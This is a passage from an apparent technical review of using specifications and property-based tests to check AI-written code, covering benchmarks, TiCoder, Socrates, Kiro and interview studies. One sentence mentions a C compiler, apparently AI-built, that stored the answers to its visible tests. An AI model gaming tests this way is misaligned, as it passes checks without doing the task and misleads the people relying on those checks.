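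Spec-Driven PBT found more bugs in total, 126 to 113, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). When Shukla and colleagues compared three runs of each method, Spec-Driven PBT averaged 123 and the code-only agent averaged 126. The kinds of bugs differed more consistently, with input handling accounting for 26–27% of the bugs in each Spec-Driven run and 42–48% in each code-only run. Some of the lack of overlap between the two methods is probably also chance, because two runs of the same agent can find different bugs. The six runs found 270 distinct candidates, but no single run found more than 131.

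Shukla and colleagues also tried a stricter separation. One agent settled on its properties from the requirements before reading any code, and another settled on them from the code without seeing the requirements. The first found 78 candidate bugs and the second found 117, with 37 in common. Working from the requirements alone therefore missed 80 candidates, and working from the code alone missed 41. This is a good reason to use both the specification, to decide what counts as correct, and the code, to suggest where to look for bugs.

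### What a test writer gains from a specification

Shukla and colleagues hide the code at first because a test writer who sees faulty code may take the fault as intended behaviour. They credit this finding to Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, who give it as their reason for never showing test writers the code. All the test writers in that paper's main experiment worked without the code, so the experiment did not measure the effect of seeing it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared the two conditions directly and found that tests a model wrote after faulty code had a detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests it wrote independently.

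Haeri and Ghelichi measured the value of the specification itself. Claude models wrote short Python functions from brief descriptions that left out some of the rules, such as what to do when a lower limit is greater than an upper one. Of 48 functions, 30 were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from different information:

| What the test writer worked from | Faulty functions caught, out of 30 |
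|---|---|
| The description | 0 |
| The description, with instructions to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The description, with instructions to test edge cases | 18 |
| The description, with instructions to write general properties | 28 |
| The full specification, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification, as a list of rules | 30 |

The general properties did almost as well as the full list of rules, probably because random inputs reached cases that the other test writers had not thought of. But two of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the specification allows. None of the tests based on the list of rules rejected the reference program.

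The comparison probably overstates what a specification would add in ordinary use. The models that wrote the functions were given only the brief description, so the test writers with the full specification had rules that those models lacked. If both had worked from the same specification, the programs would probably have had fewer of these faults to catch.

Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the specification. When they deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only six faulty functions instead of 30 and falsely accepted the rest, although the remaining tests were still accurate. When they instead added a wrong rule that endorsed the fault, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests expected incorrect behaviour and so risked rejecting correct code. Asking a model to infer the rules from the brief description recovered only part of the benefit, because the model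 mostly restated what the description already covered.

### Measuring correctness and completeness

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measure both false rejection and false acceptance by model-written postconditions, using 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. Let f be the original function, g₁, …, gₖ its mutants, T the inputs in the project's tests, and P the postconditions that a model writes. Then P is

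- correct if P(x, f(x)) holds for every x ∈ T
- complete if it is correct and, for every mutant gⱼ, P(x, gⱼ(x)) fails for at least one x ∈ T

"Complete" here means that the properties catch every mutant. Barr and colleagues instead call an oracle complete if it never rejects an acceptable program, which is closer to what Zhang and Zhai call "correct".

The table shows the percentage of the time each model wrote a correct or complete set in one attempt and in at least one of five. Each figure is an average over both languages and three kinds of source: the code, a description, or both.

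| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, five attempts | Complete, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 80.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4 | 9.4 | 39.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The completeness scores also make the property sets look worse than they are, because a set fails if it misses a single mutant. The functions average about 24 mutants each, and a set with an independent 95% chance of catching each one would catch all 24 only 29% of the time.

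Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions from the two strongest models. In 54% of them, the model misused the language for writing postconditions, and in 34% it required behaviour that neither the code nor the description supported. A short guide to the language raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correctness to 81.4% but its completeness to only 28.3%. Most of the missed mutants returned a wrong value that the postconditions did not rule out. For example, a postcondition might require a function to return a positive number without specifying which one.

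Models that saw only the description had the largest gap between correctness and completeness, and adding the description when models already had the code made little difference. The apparent conflict with the case for working from specifications may reflect the studies' different assumptions about the code. Zhang and Zhai treat the original code as correct, so a model that copies its behaviour into a postcondition gets full marks, whereas in Shukla and colleagues' study the code might be wrong. A PostcondBench score therefore shows how well a model can describe working code, and is weaker evidence of whether it would notice that an agent had misunderstood a request.

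Catching real faults used to be much harder for models. In the 2024 study nl2postcond, model-written postconditions caught about one in eight of a collection of real bugs in Java programs. PBT-Bench, a newer benchmark by Jing and colleagues, has 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. An agent gets credit for a bug only if one of its tests fails on the faulty version and passes on the correct one. With Claude Opus 5, Shukla and colleagues' method caught 88% of the bugs and the code-driven method caught 85%. Both agents could read the documentation on this benchmark, and 84% of the bugs caught by either agent were caught by both.

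Shukla and colleagues had to rewrite PBT-Bench's documentation before using the benchmark, because the original sometimes stated the properties to test or described the bugs. Their scores are therefore not comparable with results that used the original documentation. The benchmark measures how many bugs the tests catch but not how many tests wrongly reject the correct library, so an agent could score highly while writing many false properties.

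### When one model writes both the program and the properties

Suppose a model misreads the shop's request for "20% off and a £5 voucher" and writes a program that deducts the voucher first. The model may then write a property requiring the price to be 80% of the basket total after the voucher is deducted. The program satisfies this property on every basket, and the property would look strong under mutation testing because it would catch almost any change to the calculation.

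Having a separate writer produce the properties helps only if that writer and the code's writer make different mistakes, as with voting among several programs. If the second writer repeats 80% of the first one's misreadings, the properties can catch at most a fifth of them.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are likely to share blind spots. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes a manual review of about 650 partly correct programs, many of which had the same underlying fault even when they failed different tests. The faults tended to concentrate in particular models.

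*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Four models wrote test suites from specifications alone. The researchers ran each suite on a correct human-written program and on any wrong programs the same model had written for that request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the model's wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
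| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

If a suite passed or failed programs at random, its two percentages would add up to about 100. Claude Fable 5's add up to only 69, so its suites seem to have passed its own wrong programs more often than a correct program by someone else. This would happen if the model misread the specification the same way in its tests and its programs. It would also happen if the model made the same harmless choices in both where the specification left details open, and the human chose differently. The figures in the last column are very uncertain. Claude Fable 5's comes from only seven projects, and the true value could be between 1% and 29%. GPT-5.6's percentages add up to 81, which could be chance.

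*Who Verifies the Builder?* compares tests written by the model session that wrote the code with tests written by a separate session. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. A fresh session of the same model wrote tests from the specification before seeing any of the first session's work, then added more after reading the code. The fresh session's tests detected an average of 95% of 46 planted faults, compared with 85% for the original session's tests. When GPT-5.5, a model from another company, took the fresh session's place, its tests also detected 85%.

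This suggests that a fresh start helps and that changing models does not, but the experiment did not test shared misreading. The original session wrote correct programs in all 15 runs, so it had not misread anything the hidden tests covered, but its tests were less thorough. In one service, for example, it correctly tied a payment key to the user instead of the login session, but never tested this. The comparison between companies also involved only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

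The experiment did produce a useful result about unclear requests, from a specification in which the researchers had left five points open. When the fresh session read the specification before the code, it asked about two of those points in most runs. When it read the specification and code together, neither it nor the original session asked about those two points. A model that has seen the code may not notice that the specification left a choice open, because the code already contains one answer.

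A proper test of shared misreading would start with requests that models misread, written by people who can say what they meant. Researchers would collect programs based on those misreadings, along with correct ones, and set aside those with ordinary coding mistakes. Four writers would produce properties from each request on the same budget: the session that wrote the program, a fresh session of the same model, a different model of similar ability, and a person. Each would work once with the code and once without it.

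If only the properties written in the original session accepted the misread programs, writing them in a fresh session would be enough to fix the problem. If properties from the fresh session also accepted those programs but the other model's did not, developers would have a good reason to pay for a second model. If even the human-written properties accepted them, the request would be unclear, and only the user could settle what it meant.

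## How users can state and confirm what they want

The shop's request for "20% off and a £5 voucher" has two readings. If a basket costs b pounds, the customer pays 0.8b − 5 when the percentage comes off first and 0.8(b − 5) when the voucher does. Either formula is a complete specification that accepts every program that follows its reading and rejects every program that follows the other. Better generators and more mutants can't reveal which formula the owner wants, so somebody has to ask her in a form she can answer.

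### From single tests to full specifications

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He argues that it has become the main obstacle to reliable software, because developers now accept large amounts of AI-written code without reading it. His proposal is that tools should translate informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. These range from partial to complete:

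- A test gives the right output for one input.
- A code contract, such as a postcondition, covers many inputs, and a tester checks it by running the program. Property-based tests belong here.
- A logical contract, written in a language such as Dafny, lets a verifier try to prove the program right for every valid input.
- A domain-specific language describes one kind of program so completely that a tool can generate the code from the description. Lahiri's example is a system that produced verified parsers for 20 network formats.

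A user with little at stake can stop after a few tests aimed at points where different models would probably write different programs, while a bank might specify much more. But a fuller specification also gives the user more to confirm, and Lahiri holds that only the user can confirm it. Developers can test code against a specification, but the specification itself can only be tested against the user's intent.

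He suggests partial substitutes, such as scoring a specification by whether it accepts known correct outputs and rejects altered ones. Any mistake in the known outputs carries over to the score. If someone recorded £36 as the right price for a £50 basket, the wrong formula would get full marks.

In an article calling for research, Lahiri argues that specification is the central problem but does not measure whether it is. Some failures have little to do with unclear intent. For example, the C compiler that stored the answers to its visible tests did not result from a misunderstanding of the request.

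### Asking about one well-chosen input

Lahiri's main example of how to consult the user is TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe in detail. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then scores each test t by how evenly it divides them:

s(t) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

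TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. The user answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that its input is invalid. After a pass or fail, TiCoder discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer and can show another test.

Suppose seven of ten candidate programs for the shop deduct the voucher first and three take off the percentage first. One test checks that a £50 basket without a voucher costs £40. All ten candidates pass, so the test scores 0 and isn't worth asking the owner about. Another checks that a £50 basket with a voucher costs £35. Three pass and seven fail, so it scores 3/7, or about 0.43. The owner confirms £35, so TiCoder discards the seven failing programs, which would have won a majority vote. It also keeps the approved test for checking later versions.

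An earlier paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), evaluated the tool with simulated users. They answered an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval before TiCoder found a test that matched the intended behaviour.

Fakhoury and colleagues then tried the method on 15 people, most of them PhD students, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. In each task, participants had to identify the one correct program among five candidates. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty ones. With no tests to judge, participants scored an average of 0.40 out of 1. The average rose to 0.84 when they first said whether two tests should pass, and to 0.64 when they had to supply the expected outputs themselves. Only the rise to 0.84 was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder.

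GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the results from the human participants may be less so. Those results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose tests that would each eliminate one or two of the five programs. The participants also worked from someone else's task description, so the study shows that people can apply a clear description to an example, but not that they can work out what they themselves want.

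One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but about half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. This mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues say that users must be able to skip questions they are unsure about.

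### Choosing between descriptions

A later system, Socrates, asks users about general behaviour instead of single inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, in which she is blonde, smiling and on the far left. Programs that don't blur blonde people, smiling people or the leftmost person would all produce the same result. Socrates therefore describes an imaginary photo in which these features belong to different people and asks who should stay unblurred.

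Each question pairs a precondition with several rival postconditions, so the user's answer is a property. The shop's owner might be asked, "If a basket has both 20% off and a £5 voucher, how much should the voucher take off the final price?", with £5 and £4 as the choices. Her answer would apply to every basket with both discounts, whereas TiCoder's question covered only one basket.

Barnaby and colleagues compared the two styles of question with 18 computer science students. The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of questions that asked for the correct output on a given input. In simulations, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. But the simulated users never made mistakes, and the intended program was always among the starting candidates.

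Real users' mistakes would add up over several questions. On table-rearranging tasks, the students answered 93.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Socrates needed an average of 4.4 questions in the simulations. If mistakes are independent, about 75% of sessions would have none. For the older method, with 86.7% accuracy and an average of 5.1 questions, the figure is about 48%.

In both studies, people were better at judging an answer than at producing one. This is a good reason to offer users choices, although they may also accept a plausible wrong answer. Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants who accepted 0 might have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

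### When every candidate makes the same choice

TiCoder's questions can cover only differences between its candidate programs. If all ten candidates deduct the voucher first, every test scores 0 and the owner never learns that there was a choice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) investigates how often this happens. Mitsui's summary of its results in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports that models settled on a single wrong reading for 3% of HumanEval tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

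Tests written by a model often miss the choice too. Mitsui made 40 tasks, each with one deliberately open question, and wrote two programs per task that differed only in their answer to that question. Three models then wrote 600 test suites from the task descriptions, and 42.7% of the suites had no test that passed on one program and failed on the other.

Mitsui instead creates the disagreement on purpose. A model lists the points the request leaves open. For each one, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point, and the system looks for an input on which they give different outputs. The user picks one of the outputs. The system saves the point, the input and the choice as a "decision pin", which it can give to the model as an instruction and run later as a test.

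With two models, this method found an input that distinguished Mitsui's own pair of programs for 37 of the 40 tasks. The finished pins identified the intended decision for 34 tasks with one model and 36 with the other. As instructions, the pins worked no better than a written rule that stated its scope clearly. The tasks were short, and Mitsui evaluated the pins, not how people would handle the questions.

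Users could face too many questions. When a model reviewed the requirements for ten of the tasks, it always found the open point, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points it listed were about the open one. A user who has to settle seven questions about every small function will probably start clicking without reading.

### Requirements that become tests

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts from requirements instead of candidate programs. The user and an agent write them in EARS, a fixed sentence pattern. In Kiro's documentation, *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives an example from a car sales application. "WHEN" introduces an event, a user marking a car as a favourite, and "THE System SHALL" introduces the required response, showing that car in her list of favourites. The rule has to hold for every user and every car.

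Kiro works out which requirements it can test, extracts properties from them, and links each property to its requirement so that the user can compare the two. If the user runs the tests, Kiro generates hundreds or thousands of random cases and shrinks any that fail. The user can then discuss the failure with the agent and decide whether to change the code, the test or the requirement.

This last choice can reveal a case the user had not considered. Suppose the application hides cars that have been sold, and the test fails because someone added a sold car to their favourites. The code may be wrong, or the user may have meant the requirement only for cars still on sale. According to the documentation, Kiro can also change the code automatically when a test fails. If the requirement was wrong, an automatic change would break a program that did what the user wanted.

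Before writing any code or tests for a bug fix, Kiro shows the user the suspected condition that triggers the bug, its suspected cause, and the behaviour expected after the fix. In one example, deleting an item from a search tree crashes the program when the right-hand branch has no left-hand branch of its own. The user can object that this condition is too narrow or too broad.

Kiro's makers admit that its property tests have several limits. Passing tests are evidence that a program is correct, but they don't prove it. A property that is too weak or wrong will pass while the program misbehaves. Some requirements are hard to express as properties, especially those that depend on outside services or unpredictable behaviour. The tests are also optional by default, so a user can approve a careful set of requirements and never check the program against them.

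The claims of benefit come from the vendor, which promises in its documentation that users will save time and find more bugs, but gives no measurements. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* says only that the company believes property-based testing is more effective at finding bugs.

### What experienced developers find hard

For *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024), Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues interviewed developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In 16 of the 30 interviews, developers said that writing specifications slowed them down. One developer thought the most common problem was "not knowing what properties to test".

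Some of the difficulty came from functions that depend on hidden data that changes between calls, or on large outside systems whose behaviour is hard to state. Another difficulty would remain even with simple programs. One developer could tell at once whether an example's output was acceptable, but found it very hard to turn that judgement into a rule. Someone like him could answer TiCoder's questions more easily than he could write a property.

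Most of the developers interviewed used properties only where they were obvious. The most popular kind, which came up in 17 interviews, compared the program with a reference implementation, so the developers didn't have to state the rules at all.

Reading properties seems easier than writing them. Developers in 18 interviews valued properties in code review, and developers in 12 mentioned their use as documentation or communication. One developer said he dreaded reading 10,000 lines of tests, and that a short property gave him much more confidence in the code. Properties also stay up to date better than comments, because the tests fail when the code stops matching them.

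The interviewees were mostly experienced programmers who liked the method, and the interviewers were researchers who work on it. A shop owner couldn't read the programmers' properties, written in the programming language OCaml. She could read Kiro's sentences, but she would have to trust that the agent had turned each one into the right test.

### Whether people notice a wrong or missing property

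The available evidence suggests that even experts can misjudge a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include every shared element. An automated check exposed the gap, and across the whole collection of specifications it found three that reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

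*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports a similar problem in human-written specifications. Its method flagged about 10% of those published in widely cited benchmarks as leaving out part of the intended behaviour.

Lahiri's article also contains a postcondition that allows an unintended result, apparently by accident. The postcondition is for a user who wants to delete every number that occurs more than once. It requires that each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that each number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the intended result is 1, 3, 4, but 1, 1, 3, 4 also meets both requirements because neither limits how often a number can appear in the result.

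People may look even less closely once a test passes. In 11 of Goldstein and colleagues' interviews, developers admitted not thinking as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Some stopped improving a property after it caught a couple of bugs.

This suggests that asking a user to approve a page of properties is a weak safeguard against omissions, though none of the evidence directly measures how well users spot mistakes in properties written for their own requests. A tool could instead look for strange outputs that satisfy every property and ask whether the user would accept them. Someone who had overlooked the gap in the postcondition would probably notice that 1, 1, 3, 4 was wrong. This approach would also suit users because people seem better at judging answers than producing them.

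### Wishes that properties leave out

Some requirements concern the code itself, not only its behaviour. The agents' Angular demo passed every test and had the required behavioural properties, but they left a library unused and so did not meet the request for reusable components. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, gave another example in an interview with Software Engineering Radio. His team wanted a service written entirely in safe Rust, but a program with `unsafe` blocks could return the same outputs. The Rust compiler can enforce the ban on `unsafe` blocks, and a structural audit can find an unused library. It is harder to check automatically whether other developers would find the library convenient.

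A program can also return the right output but do something unwanted along the way. Mitsui's example is a request to find the smallest number in a list. A program could return the correct number by sorting the user's list and taking the first element, but this would change the order of the list. A tester can catch this by comparing the list before and after the call. She can also replace an email service with a stand-in that counts the messages sent. These checks treat the side effect as another output, so they work only for effects she thinks to record. Lahiri lists side effects among the open problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events as they arrive.

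Matters of taste are even harder to check. One of Brooker's properties for a database driver is that every call produces either a valid request or a helpful error message. A test can confirm that a message appears and names the missing setting, but someone has to read it to judge whether it is helpful. The team could use a language model for some of this reading and check its judgments against those of a few customers.

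Finally, users may discover what they want only when they see what they asked for. Antithesis (2026), a company that sells testing tools, describes a user who asked a model for a program that packs items into bins. The model wrote a fast program that uses a near-optimal number of bins, and the user responded, "That's not what I wanted". According to its documentation, the program uses at most 11/9 of the minimum number of bins, plus one, so it might use 12 bins where nine would do. The program would still have satisfied a property requiring every item to be in exactly one bin.

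The usual way to find out what users want is to show them a working version early. Brooker describes teams that revise their specification after customers see a program that already passes its tests. In the packing example, the user could add the property that the items would not fit in fewer bins. A tester could check this on small sets of items by trying every arrangement, but that soon becomes impractical as the sets grow.
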